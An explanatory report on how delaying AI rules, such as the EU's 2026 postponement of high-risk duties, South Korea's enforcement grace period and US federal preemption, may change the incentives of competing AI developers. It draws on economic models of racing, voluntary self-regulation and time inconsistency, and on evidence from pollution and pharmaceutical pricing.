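# How Postponing AI Regulation Affects Competition Among AI Developers

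## What is regulatory delay, and what does it have to do with an AI race?

On 27 July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force and postponed the main duties for high-risk AI systems, such as software that sorts job applicants or scores borrowers. Those duties had been due to apply on 2 August.

Regulatory delay is any gap between the date firms expected a rule to apply to them and the date it does. Governments in Europe, Asia and North America have all delayed AI rules, some saying that firms need more time and others that strict rules would make the country lose its lead. A handful of companies are competing to build the most capable models. It is hard to tell whether later rules make that competition more reckless, because "delay" can refer to several different decisions and the delayed rules often don't apply to the companies in the race.

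### Four kinds of delay

Sometimes a delayed rule is never adopted. In September 2022 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed a directive that would have made it easier for people harmed by an AI system to win damages. The Commission withdrew it in October 2025, according to the European Parliament's tracking page, *AI liability directive*. Kroet (2025) reported in *EU Commission confirms ditching of AI liability and patents proposals* that the Commission saw "no foreseeable agreement" on the text.

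In other cases, the rule already exists and only its start date changes, which is postponement in the strict sense. The EU's high-risk rules, for example, now start in December 2027 for stand-alone systems and in August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices.

A government can also let a law take effect on schedule but delay enforcing it. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, but the science ministry is generally deferring investigations and fines for at least a year, with exceptions for serious harm such as loss of life, according to the US International Trade Administration's guide for exporters, *South Korea AI Basic Act*. The Korean outlet Digital Today, in *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content*, called this a "de facto deferral of regulation". That seems right, because a firm has had the legal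 duty since January but is unlikely to be fined for neglecting it until the grace period ends.

Finally, one authority can stop another from regulating. In December 2025 President Trump signed the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which directed the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. When a federal law or order overrides state law, lawyers call it federal preemption. The order does not itself repeal any state law, but state rules that firms were expecting may now come late or not at all, and the national standard that is supposed to replace them has no date. Even a temporary bar can be long in this industry. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, objected to a proposal in Congress to block some state rules for three years, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI," according to *Panelists Debate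 Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

All of these differ from the ordinary lag of law behind technology, which nobody decides on. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, described such a lag when it warned that the most capable models "are advancing faster than our ability to manage the risks". Delay requires a date, or at least a promise, that firms could have planned around and that someone then let lapse. Britain has gone from lag to delay. Keir Starmer's government promised comprehensive AI legislation, but by autumn 2026 no government bill had appeared, as the legal site Mondaq noted in *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. Because ministers never set a date, nobody can say how late the bill is.

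Lag and delay can also occur together. In the EU, the technical standards that would have told firms how to comply with the law were not ready, as *EU AI Act compliance deadline is here* (TechTarget, 2026) described. Slow committees caused the problem, and legislators then chose to deal with it by postponing the deadline. That choice matters for incentives because firms can learn from it how a particular government behaves when a deadline becomes awkward, whereas they learn from lag only that legislatures are slow.

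### What a developer gains by going first

A race incentive is the gain a developer expects from releasing sooner than its rivals, minus its own costs. Much of the damage a system does falls on customers, bystanders and other firms, and the developer has no commercial reason to count that part when choosing a release date. So it may release earlier than it would if it bore the whole risk. It may even release earlier than it thinks is safe, because waiting would let a less careful rival take the market.

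*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models this with three competing labs. It covers the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to spend on research into stronger models. Reaching the end of the period earlier improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any one lab wipes out the stakes of all three. In the model, the period lasts 18 months when the labs race and 69 months under a common rule, meaning a limit that binds every competitor at once.

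The difference lies in how much risk reduction a lab requires before it will wait another month. Labs acting together would lose only the ordinary value lost by waiting, which Gan sets at 0.25 percent a month, so they would accept any extra month that cut cumulative catastrophe risk by more than that. A lab acting alone counts only a third of the risk, so it requires a cut three times as large, or 0.75 percent. At racing speed, an extra month would cut the risk by 8.3 percent, which should be enough to make even a selfish lab slow down. It does not slow down because it might also lose the prize by waiting.

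The direction of the argument is solid enough, but the sizes of the effects are much less certain. Gan assumed the racing speed and then solved for the strength of competition that would produce it, so the pull of the prize is inferred rather than measured. The 18 months and the 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed both come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If that chance is below about 12 percent, the model cannot reproduce the assumed speed. The model also covers only how fast labs develop AI, and a lab can develop quickly while releasing slowly.

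*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each decide when to stop advancing a technology whose risks rise as it improves. While the risk is low relative to the extra profit, a firm carries on whatever its rival does. Once the risk is high enough, it would rather stop, but only if the rival stops too. Some executives say they are in this second position. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused as well. He answered "I think so", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that. Both were answering a hypothetical question, and neither committed to anything. If they were sincere, a common rule would give their firms something they want but cannot arrange themselves, and delaying it would prolong a race that neither likes. If the firms are still at the earlier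 stage, the rule would hold them back against their will, which gives them good reason to lobby for delay.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind in a two-player race chose the unsafe option more often than participants who were ahead, and pairs who had both played unsafe tended to keep doing so. Company boards may not behave like people playing a simplified game, but the result fits the common complaint that laggards are the ones who cut corners.

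*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that competition does not always make products less safe. Customers may pay for reliability, and developers may fear what a government will do after an accident. One anonymous respondent in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, expected developers to want to avoid an AI version of Three Mile Island, the 1979 American nuclear accident, because of the public and regulatory backlash.

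That fear is one form of regulatory threat, which is the prospect that a binding rule will apply to a firm by some date. The threat's credibility is the probability the firm assigns to the rule applying as announced. Suppose a firm would face a €10 million penalty for ignoring a rule and thinks it 80 percent likely that the rule will apply and that the regulator will catch it. Its expected penalty is €8 million, so it will spend up to about that much on complying. If its estimate falls to 30 percent, the expected penalty falls to €3 million, even though the law hasn't changed. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) says that fear of costly regulatory action can make safety profitable, while fierce competition may distort the calculation.

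Politicians and companies also cite the race as a reason to delay regulation. The White House order states, "To win, United States AI companies must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation." OpenAI has warned that development will move to jurisdictions with minimal oversight. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which quotes that warning, disputes the premise that oversight slows developers so badly, and calls the "wild west" of Chinese AI largely a myth. Delay may intensify the race, and belief in a race certainly helps to produce delay, so finding the two together does not show which came first.

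### Which developers a delay reaches

The companies in this race are frontier developers, firms that train models at or near the highest capability available. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. A start-up that sells software for screening job applicants, or a bank that uses AI to score loans, may never train a large model. Legislators have mostly written separate rules for the two groups.

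The EU AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is intended for use in listed sensitive areas, such as hiring or credit, or forms part of a regulated product. The Act sets different duties for general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of tasks and which other firms build into many products. The July 2026 regulation did not suspend or defer those duties, as the law firm Steptoe pointed out in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*. They have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026, the date when the high-risk rules had been due to apply. South Korea similarly distinguishes "high-impact" uses of AI from very large systems, which are defined partly by the use of more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training. A bill in the US Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would cover only developers above the same figure, according to Broadband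 Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

The best-known postponement of an AI rule therefore did little directly for the companies racing at the frontier. It gave them one small reprieve, by letting providers of generative systems already on the market wait until 2 December 2026 to start marking AI-generated content. Britain's missing bill affects them much more directly. Testing of frontier models there still depends on voluntary cooperation, and each company judges its own models against its own safety threshold, as the Society for Computers & Law reported in *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

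The high-risk rules can also affect frontier developers. A frontier developer that sells its own hiring tool is subject to them, and a firm that builds a high-risk product on another company's model will want documentation from that company. The EU's postponement could have affected the frontier race in either way, but anyone who argues that it sped up the race has to show how it did so.

### Three channels

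Delay can matter simply because the rules start later. Sellers of stand-alone high-risk systems in the EU have 16 more months in which they can put off the cost of complying and keep selling products that the rules might have kept off the market. They will still face that cost later unless their products are exempt, and the law firm White & Case advised clients in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* that the extra time "does not materially reduce the work required". But a later start date lets more products qualify for the EU's legacy exemption, which spares systems whose type and model reached the market before that date, provided the design stays unchanged.

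Delay can also raise or lower the credibility of deadlines. A firm that has seen one deadline move may well expect the next to move too. But a deadline without written standards was perhaps never very believable, and a later one with the standards in place could be more so. The EU's legislators evidently hoped for this. In the preamble to their regulation, they asked the Commission to have the supporting measures ready in time "to avoid further delays".

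Postponing a rule can reward firms that did not prepare for it. A firm that hired compliance staff and redesigned its product for August 2026 has already spent the money, while a competitor that gambled on a delay has not. Guru Sethupathy, who runs AI governance at the software company Optro, told TechTarget that firms should not treat the extra time "as an excuse to wait". Optro sells compliance software and so benefits when firms prepare early, but the money they spend may not be wasted. Corporate buyers have begun to screen their AI suppliers for risk whether or not the law requires it, and a supplier that prepared early can show them its tests and documents.

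These effects can work against each other. If a government postpones a deadline by a year and uses the time to finish the standards, firms are freer during that year and may take the new date more seriously than the old one, but those that prepared early lose money. The later date alone could either intensify or ease racing, because it removes a restraint but also a reason to rush a product out before the rule applies. South Korea's grace period left the law's starting date unchanged. That gives firms less reason to doubt the government's commitment to the law, but a firm that ignored it for the first year would probably have lost very little.

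## When does the threat of a future rule change what firms do now?

In 1968 the economist Gary Becker used the expected penalty, its size multiplied by its probability, to explain what deters criminals. When a rule has not started yet, a firm also has to consider how far off the date is and how much less a future loss matters to it than a present one. Economists measure that markdown with a discount rate. At 10 percent a year, a loss of 110 next year weighs the same as a loss of 100 today. With both additions the formula becomes:

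expected loss today = p × L ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ

Here p is the rule's credibility, L is what the firm loses if it is unprepared when the rule applies, r is the discount rate and t is the number of years until then. Preparing is worthwhile if the expected loss, discounted to the present, is larger than the cost of preparing.

### Preparing for a rule

Suppose preparing now costs a firm 10, and being unprepared when the rule applies would cost it 25 in fines, lost sales and hurried redesign. Its discount rate is 10 percent a year. If the firm sees an 80 percent chance of a rule in one year, the expected cost of being unprepared is 18.2 in present value. That is more than the cost of preparing, so the firm prepares.

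If the date moves back by 16 months, the extension that the EU gave to sellers of stand-alone high-risk systems, and the firm's belief stays at 80 percent, the expected saving falls to 16.0 and the firm still prepares. Its belief would have to drop to about 50 percent before it stopped preparing. If its belief stayed at 80 percent, it would stop only if the rule were more than seven years away. In this example, a 16-month delay weakens the incentive to prepare about as much as a fall in belief from 80 to 70 percent. A postponement may well also lower the firm's belief, which can easily weaken the incentive more than the delay itself does.

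The result depends on the discount rate. A start-up short of cash might discount the future at 40 percent a year. Preparing would then save it 14.3 under the original date but only 9.1 under the later one, so the delay alone is enough to stop it from preparing.

The example also assumes that firms must prepare now or never, but they can often prepare later. If the work takes a year, a firm with a one-year deadline has to start today, while a firm with 28 months can wait 16 months and then see whether the government still plans to enforce the rule. Even a firm that is certain to prepare gains by waiting, because a cost of 10 paid 16 months from now is equivalent to only 8.8 today. So a postponement can halt the work for 16 months without changing anyone's belief or the number of firms that eventually comply. How much this delay matters depends on how the products affect people in the meantime.

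Segerson and Wu (2006), in *Nonpoint pollution control*, modeled such a threat to farms that pollute a shared river. The regulator lets the farmers meet a water-quality target in their own way and promises a permanent tax if they miss it. In the model, the threat can be enough to make the farmers meet the target, so the regulator never has to collect the tax. But if the regulator dropped the threat after one good year, the farmers would stop their efforts the next year. Segerson and Wu also assume that the farmers believe the regulator, which is reasonable only if imposing the tax costs the regulator little compared with what it achieves. The farmers may still miss the target if the tax covers only future pollution, but a regulator that can also tax past pollution can design the tax so that meeting the target is the only stable outcome.

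### Restraint meant to keep a rule away

A firm that prepares for a rule assumes it will take effect. Firms can also restrain themselves in the hope of preventing or weakening the rule, which is called pre-emptive self-regulation (unrelated to federal preemption). In 1995, for instance, six large Wall Street firms agreed to tighten their controls on derivatives sales to try to head off legal restrictions.

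Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, modelled a regulator that offers a polluter a voluntary agreement when legislation is possible. With a single firm, there is always an agreement that both sides would accept, and how much the firm cleans up depends on the probability of legislation. Suppose the law would cost the firm 100 and has a 40 percent chance of passing. The firm will then accept any agreement that costs it up to 40. Each additional unit of clean-up usually costs more than the last. If the total cost rises with the square of the amount cleaned up, spending 40 achieves about 63 percent of what the law would require. If the chance of legislation falls to 10 percent, the firm will agree to at most about 32 percent. Segerson and Miceli found that a higher probability generally leads to more clean-up, and that a high enough probability can,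 but does not always, produce the best outcome for society.

Their model leaves open where the threat comes from. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, traced it to citizens who might organise. In their three-stage game, firms first choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Citizens see the cuts and decide whether to pay the cost of organising and lobbying for a stricter rule. If they do, the firms lobby against it. Finally, the firms produce and sell their goods under whatever limits result.

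Firms can sometimes head off a rule by restraining themselves, because campaigning for the rule is costly for citizens. Say a rule would be worth 100 to citizens and winning it would cost them 30. Firms that voluntarily provide a little more than 70 can keep them from campaigning. If campaigning would cost citizens more than 100, they won't campaign anyway, and the firms need do nothing. If it would cost them only 2, the firms would have to provide a little more than 98, which is nearly as expensive as the rule itself, so they may prefer to fight over the rule and try to weaken it. Self-regulation therefore disappears when the threat is very weak, and it can also disappear when the threat is very strong. Under some assumptions about costs, however, the firms in the model keep restraining themselves even when organising is free, because lobbying is still expensive.

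The model assumes that firms cannot undo their voluntary cuts, for instance because they have built them into their factories. An AI company can usually withdraw a pledge much more easily, so a pledge would give citizens less reason to stop pushing for regulation.

### A likelier rule can mean less restraint

Firms' voluntary restraint depends on the probability that a bill passes once someone has campaigned for it, as well as on the cost of campaigning. *Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2004) varies that probability and finds that restraint can disappear in the middle of the range and return near the top. The table applies the paper's equations to a group whose campaign costs a tenth of what the full rule would be worth to it, and sets the industry's cost of complying with the rule at 100.

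| Chance that the bill passes | Share of the rule's standard that firms must meet to prevent a campaign | Cost of meeting it | Expected cost of doing nothing | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 0 | 0 | Do nothing |
| 15% | 33% | 11 | 15 | Restraint |
| 50% | 80% | 64 | 50 | Do nothing |
| 90% | 89% | 79 | 90 | Restraint |

If a campaign has a 5 percent chance of success, the group does not campaign. At 15 percent, a modest effort by the firms satisfies it. At 50 percent, it will campaign unless the firms concede most of what it wants, and they would rather risk legislation. Between 50 and 90 percent, the firms' loss from satisfying the group rises only from 64 to 79, while their expected loss from risking legislation rises from 50 to 90, so restraint is again the better choice by 90 percent.

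When firms come to see a rule as less likely, they may therefore do less voluntarily, or they may do more. In this example, a fall in the probability from 90 to 50 percent ends their restraint, while a fall from 50 to 15 percent brings a little of it back. Preparing for the rule, however, always becomes less worthwhile as the probability falls. New voluntary measures after a government postpones a rule do not show that companies still expect it to apply.

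Lyon and Maxwell also looked at firms that do not know how easily their opponents can organise. Such firms sometimes do more than they would if they knew, to guard against the group that could organise most easily. This might explain why 28 large companies had promised through the Chicago Climate Exchange to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by 4 percent by 2006, while the Bush administration flatly rejected mandatory limits.

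### Who sets the odds, and who pays

So far this section has treated the chance of a rule as outside firms' control, but firms can also try to change it. In Glachant (2003), *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats*, that chance depends on a lobbying contest between polluters and environmentalists. In the model, a voluntary agreement that leaves society better off still always emerges, and it is more efficient than the rule would have been.

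*Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement When Firms Self-Regulate* (Fleckinger and Glachant, 2010) models a regulator that decides how hard to push a bill through the legislature. The more a firm has already done voluntarily, the less the bill would add, so the regulator pushes less hard and the bill becomes less likely to pass. If the regulator then settles for a voluntary agreement, it negotiates with a weaker threat of legislation, and society ends up worse off than if the firm had done nothing on its own at first. In the model, self-regulation improves matters only when the regulator has no option of an agreement and must legislate. A company that self-regulates early may therefore give the government a reason to delay regulation.

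A firm can also spend money on lobbying against a rule instead of preparing for it. In the earlier example, with the rule 28 months away, a campaign that cut the chance of the rule from 80 to 20 percent would leave an unprepared firm with an expected loss of 4. Lobbying would then be a better choice than preparing if the firm's share of the campaign cost less than 6. A firm that has already prepared gains nothing from such a campaign and may want the rule to arrive on time.

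A firm that prepares for a rule protects only itself, but if its restraint persuades a legislature to leave the industry alone, its rivals benefit without having done anything. Segerson and Miceli found that this temptation to free-ride makes an agreement less likely when there are several firms. Maxwell and colleagues found that it reduces voluntary effort without always eliminating it. A firm may still do its part if it thinks the arrangement would otherwise collapse. Maxwell and colleagues concluded that competition authorities should let firms coordinate on pollution cuts, provided that the firms' efforts do not overly weaken citizens' ability to lobby.

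Evidence from pollution is mixed on whether voluntary action is easier in an industry with few firms, such as frontier AI. Maxwell and colleagues cite work by Seema Arora and Timothy Cason, who found voluntary cuts more likely in industries with many competitors. Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, instead estimated lower emissions in more concentrated industries.

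### What happened to toxic emissions

American factories have had to report their releases of many toxic chemicals since 1987. Over the next five years, releases of 17 of those chemicals fell by 40 percent. Maxwell and colleagues describe all 17 as unregulated at the time, but Innes and Sam point out that an international treaty on the ozone layer was already phasing out two of them. Those two made up less than 15 percent of the total in 1988, so even their complete disappearance would leave most of the fall unexplained.

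Maxwell and colleagues attributed much of the fall in toxic releases to the threat of regulation. Their proxy for that threat was the number of Sierra Club and Natural Resources Defense Council members per resident in each state, reasoning that people who already belong to a conservation group are easier to organise. They compared this with toxic releases per dollar of industrial output from 1987 to 1992. Because pollution might itself affect membership, they used the membership predicted by each state's education, voting and other characteristics. States with higher predicted membership had lower releases and cut them by more. Emission rates also converged over the period in every state except Montana.

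The pattern fits the theory, but it also fits other explanations. States with many conservationists may have stricter inspectors or more demanding customers. Firms that reported releases also lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day the figures first came out, and those whose shares fell furthest later cut their emissions by more than their industry peers. Some managers may have worried more about their share price than about Congress. And because nobody collected the data before 1987, nobody can tell how quickly emissions were already falling.

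In 1991 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked companies to join a voluntary programme for the same 17 chemicals. It was called 33/50 after its targets, cuts of 33 percent by 1992 and 50 percent by 1995 from 1988 levels. The agency invited 10,167 firms and 1,294 accepted. Firms faced no penalty for refusing to join or for missing the targets.

Innes and Sam followed 319 manufacturers from 1989 to 1995 and estimated that joining cut participants' releases by more than 45 percent of their 1990 level, mostly in the first year. They allowed for the possibility that firms that would have cleaned up anyway were more likely to join. Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?*, studied 2,034 plants owned by 197 participating firms and found no link between a plant's commitment and its emissions.

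These results conflict less than they seem to. Vidovic and Khanna compared plants that had made their own commitment with other plants whose parent companies had joined the programme. If a parent company cut pollution at all its plants, this comparison would show no effect even though the programme had worked. However, Innes and Sam mention an earlier firm-level study by Vidovic and Khanna in which the programme's effect disappeared once they allowed for general trends over time. Bi and Khanna (2012) re-examined the programme using data on individual plants. According to a review by Griffiths, Wheeler and Wolverton (2016), *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Voluntary Programs*, their results support the view that the programme reduced emissions, at least among participants that inspectors had visited beforehand.

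It is also unclear what kind of threat the participants were responding to. In Innes and Sam's data, a firm that had recently faced an enforcement action was 12 percentage points more likely to join. By 1995, joining had cut inspections by 26 to 37 percent, depending on the statistical model, and enforcement actions by 44 percent. Those firms may have joined more to get gentler treatment under existing law than out of fear of a new one. Innes and Sam did find that firms in states with more Sierra Club members were more likely to join and had lower releases, though the link with releases was statistically weak. But Vidovic and Khanna report that an earlier paper by Bi and Khanna found plants in such states less likely to join.

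Comparing firms that join a voluntary programme with firms that don't is a poor way to measure the effect of a threatened rule. The rule would apply to everyone, so both groups have the same reason to worry, and Griffiths and colleagues note that differences between them should therefore fade. They studied an Ohio programme that invited 100 of the state's largest polluters in 2007. Emissions fell significantly among the invited plants whether or not they joined. The recruitment material contained no threat, but a company on such a list might have guessed that regulation would follow if the voluntary approach failed.

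The metal-finishing industry offers a more direct test, because the government had proposed a rule there. The EPA published limits on the industry's wastewater in 1995 and proposed a stricter version in 2001. Brouhle, Griffiths and Wolverton (2009), in *Evaluating the role of EPA policy levers*, tracked 199 plants, of which 65 had joined a voluntary programme. Average air emissions, which come largely from the same processes as the wastewater, fell by 49 percent between 1995 and 2003. The programme made little difference over the whole period, though its members did better than other plants in the later years. The threat of the rule was associated with significant cuts among both members and non-members. One weakness is that Brouhle and colleagues measured changes in the threat by the share of a plant's emissions that the proposed rule would cover, so a plant that cut those emissions would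 change both the measure of the threat and the result it was supposed to explain.

In 2003 the EPA exempted metal finishers from the final rule after calculating that it would close half of the industry's job shops. The plants had faced the threat of the rule for eight years, and they seem to have responded to it. A threat can evidently remain credible through a long wait if the government keeps giving firms reasons to believe in it. The EPA had tightened its proposal after six years and said at the time that leaving the industry out would be wrong. But the study cannot separate the effect of the rule's date from the effect of firms' belief that it would come, because the EPA never moved a fixed deadline while leaving everything else unchanged.

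### What drug companies did with their prices

When President Clinton took office in 1993, American drug companies had good reason to expect price controls. Ellison and Mullin (2001), in *Gradual Incorporation of Information*, found that drug shares fell by 52.3 percent relative to the market between January 1992 and October 1993, while his health reform took shape. The fall is an unusually clear sign that investors believed in the threat, but it doesn't measure what managers believed.

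The companies' first response illustrates the free-rider problem. Merck promised in 1990 to keep its price rises at or below inflation, but no other major company followed until reform looked likely. By March 1993, nine companies had made such pledges. Their trade association then asked the Justice Department for an exemption from antitrust law so that it could enforce a common limit, with independent audits and a procedure for handling violations. The department refused on 1 October.

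Ellison and Wolfram (2006), in *Coordinating on Lower Prices*, examined the prices of 106 leading drugs and found that companies had apparently coordinated their price increases. Of the 162 price changes between April and October 1993, 82 were increases of almost exactly 4.2 percent. No other six-month period from 1989 to 1996 had such a dense cluster. Companies that sold a larger share of their drugs to the elderly were more likely to choose that figure. They also had more to fear from price controls, which the government could most easily impose through Medicare, its insurance scheme for older people.

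Other evidence is less consistent. Companies with longer-lasting patents also had more to lose from future controls, but they were no more likely to choose 4.2 percent. An earlier version of the research, Ellison and Wolfram's *Pharmaceutical Prices and Political Activity*, found that companies with longer patents and rising political donations slowed their price increases more than their competitors did in 1992 and 1994. The difference was hard to detect in 1993, perhaps because nearly every company had made a pledge by then.

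The clustering was also much clearer in published list prices than in the prices buyers paid. Perhaps the companies could not control thousands of separate negotiations. They may also have cared most about the prices politicians could see. A regulator that relies on a threat to produce voluntary restraint has to measure the behavior it wants restrained, or companies may hold back only where others can see it.

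Congress never passed the reform, and its supporters gave up in September 1994. But Golec, Hegde and Vernon (2005), in *Pharmaceutical Stock Price Reactions to Price Constraint Threats and Firm-Level R&D Spending*, estimated that the proposal had already lowered the industry's research spending by at least $1.6 billion, which politicians had not set out to do. Companies had less reason to develop new drugs if the government might later limit what they could charge for them.

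## Why can one postponement make the next deadline less believable?

A government can announce a deadline in good faith and still have good reasons to move it when it arrives. Economists call this time inconsistency, meaning that the best policy to announce beforehand is no longer the best one to carry out. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a flood plain where building houses is bad for society. People would stay away if they were sure the government would never build dams and levees there. But they know that once enough houses stand on the plain, protecting them will be worth the cost, so they build, and the army's engineers then put up the levees.

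Patents pose the same problem. Once someone has invented a product, society gains most by letting everyone copy it, but a government that allowed this would soon see fewer inventions.

Even an honest, far-sighted government could face the problem in these examples. Kydland and Prescott assumed officials who agree on their goal and weigh the whole future correctly. But people make decisions today based on what they expect officials to do later. By the time the later officials act, people's earlier decisions are already made, and nothing makes the officials consider how expectations affected those decisions.

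### When nobody is ready

Deadlines have the same weakness. Suppose ten firms each pay 10 to prepare early, or 25 if the rule applies and they are unprepared, as in the earlier preparation example. Suppose also that applying the rule on time is worth 200 to the public. If all ten firms have prepared, the regulator can enforce the rule at no further cost to them. If none has, enforcement would cost them 250 in total, which is more than the public would gain, so a regulator that cares about both firms and the public will postpone.

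A firm that expects the other nine to be unprepared will not prepare either, because their combined loss of 225 would be enough to move the date whatever it does. But if it expects the others to prepare, it will prepare too, because the regulator will enforce the rule and the firm would lose 25 if it were the only one unprepared.

With the same firms and the same regulator, a deadline can thus hold or slip depending on whether the firms expect each other to prepare. One postponement can shift them from preparing to waiting, even if they learn nothing new about the regulator from it. This can happen only if regulators take readiness into account. Wang, Cho and Scheller-Wolf (2016), in *Green Technology Development and Adoption*, note that agencies often consider the share of firms that could meet a stricter pollution standard before imposing it.

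Choosing the date differently doesn't solve the problem. Cadot and Sinclair-Desgagné (1995) pointed out in *Innovation under the Threat of Stricter Environmental Standards* that a government that waits until the industry is ready gives firms a reason to delay preparing. If the government sets the date regardless of readiness, it will want to change the date when the industry turns out to be unprepared.

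*Perfect Equilibria in a Trade Liberalization Game* (Matsuyama, 1990) studies a close parallel, in which a government protects a firm from foreign competition and threatens to end the protection to make the firm invest. One pattern of threats produces the best possible result, and neither side would abandon it alone. But the pattern breaks down if the two can renegotiate, because a government and an unprepared firm may both prefer starting over to carrying out the threat. A second postponement of AI regulation would likewise let the government and developers start over.

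### Holding back to win a softer rule

An industry can also underperform on purpose, whereas the ten firms merely wait for one another. *Strategic responses to automobile emissions control* (Yao, 1988) models a rule that demands technology nobody has yet developed. The regulator cannot commit to a standard in advance and knows less than the industry about what the industry could invent. The industry decides jointly how much to invest in research. If the research goes well, the regulator learns that a tough standard is feasible and may impose one. So the industry invests too little, and the regulator cannot easily tell whether slow progress reflects a hard problem or a lack of effort.

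Economists call this the ratchet effect. Cadot and Sinclair-Desgagné compare it to the situation of prisoners of war, who know that if they work hard, the guards will learn how much they can do and demand more.

In Kleit's (1988) model in *Enforcing Time Inconsistent Government Regulations*, the regulator knows the firm's costs, but the firm does not know whether the head of government can overrule an agency that always wants to enforce. The firm can improve its product early or make hurried changes after the government has set the final standard. If the government grants relief, it requires the same amount of hurried work no matter how much the firm has already done, so early work only leaves the firm with a higher standard. A firm that is certain of relief therefore does no early work. By Kleit's equations, if early and late work are equally costly, a 50 percent chance of relief at the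 last deadline cuts early work to two-thirds of the efficient amount, and an 80 percent chance cuts it to one-third.

With another deadline still to come, the firm's choice is starker. It either does all the early work or, in Kleit's words, will "miss it by a great deal", because the government would still enforce the rule after a near miss. *A Second Act for the CAFE Standards* (Gerard, 2009) makes the same prediction for rules that demand new technology, and adds that regulators have little credibility when a standard looks technically impossible. If this prediction is right, a huge shortfall at the deadline is poor evidence that the standard was impossible, because the firms may have fallen far short as the surest way to get relief.

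Firms' own accounts of how ready they are may be of little use to regulators. *Regulating an Innovative Industry* (Callander and Li, 2024) models a regulator deciding whether to approve a new technology, with AI as one of its examples. Firms that are not yet in the market recommend approval whenever they would profit, whatever the harm to society, so the regulator ignores them. The established firm is more credible, but it recommends approval only if it expects to win the new market. With more competitors, it expects to win less often, so the regulator learns less. In the model, a cautious regulator then keeps the technology out, but a regulator that cannot tell whether firms are ready for a deadline may do the opposite and postpone the rule.

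Time inconsistency can also stop developers from looking for harms in the first place. *Regulation and Responsible Innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2025) cites OpenAI's decision to disband a team working on long-term risks as one motive for the research. In the paper's model, a company divides its resources between developing a product and investigating its harms, and the regulator can act only after release. If the likely harm is small or moderate, the regulator leaves a product with unknown effects on the market, so discovering harm would only expose the company to a fine. If the likely harm is large, the regulator bans the product unless someone has established how harmful it is. The company could avoid the ban by finding out, but the fine would then take all its profit.

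The company has no reason to investigate in either case, even though the regulator is doing what is best at that stage. To change this, the government has to commit to something it will later regret, such as being lenient with a company that reports harm.

### When freedom to revise a rule helps

It would be easy to conclude that a regulator that can't bind itself always gets less effort from firms. Puller (2006), in *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards*, showed that the conclusion can fail when firms compete. His game has four steps:

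1. The regulator announces a standard, such as a cut in pollution per unit of output, which may be too costly to be worthwhile with existing technology.
2. Each firm decides how much to invest in making compliance cheaper.
3. The regulator sees the results and revises the standard, up or down, to whatever is now best for society.
4. The firms compete for customers, with costs that depend on the final standard and on their own technology.

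When a firm's innovation at step 2 makes a tougher standard affordable, the regulator tightens the standard. This raises the firm's own costs, which gives it a reason not to innovate. The tighter standard also raises rivals' costs, so the firm can take some customers from rivals that have innovated less. A monopolist has no rivals, so the tighter standard only gives it a reason not to innovate.

Puller solved the game numerically. In the table, the final standard is the share of harm per unit of output that firms must eliminate, and the last column compares the gain to society with the largest gain any policy could achieve.

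| Market | Can the regulator commit? | Innovation | Final standard | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One firm | Yes | 0.12 | 0.90 | 98% |
| One firm | No | 0.00 | 0.77 | 83% |
| Two equal firms | Yes | 0.10 | 0.98 | 100% |
| Two equal firms | No | 0.08 | 0.97 | 99% |

If the regulator can't commit, a monopolist does no research at all and gets a softer standard. Two competitors do almost as much research as they would under a fixed standard. If one held back, the other could innovate and leave it facing a standard it could meet only at great expense.

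When firms' compliance costs differ, a regulator that can't commit to a standard may get more innovation than one that can. Puller found this where one firm's basic compliance cost was about 2.2 to 3 times the other's. Over most of that range, the low-cost firm could innovate enough to make the regulator set a standard that drove its rival out of the market. With a smaller gap, the low-cost firm had almost no reason to do extra research, because the regulator would ease the standard to keep both firms competing. With a very large gap, the regulator didn't regulate at all.

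This is a serious objection to the claim that lost commitment always does harm. Frontier AI, with its handful of large competitors, also looks more like Puller's two-firm market than his monopoly. But innovation is profitable in his model because the regulator can tighten the rule as soon as one firm shows that a stricter one can be met. If a regulator only ever postpones deadlines, the firm that innovated sees its rivals get relief instead.

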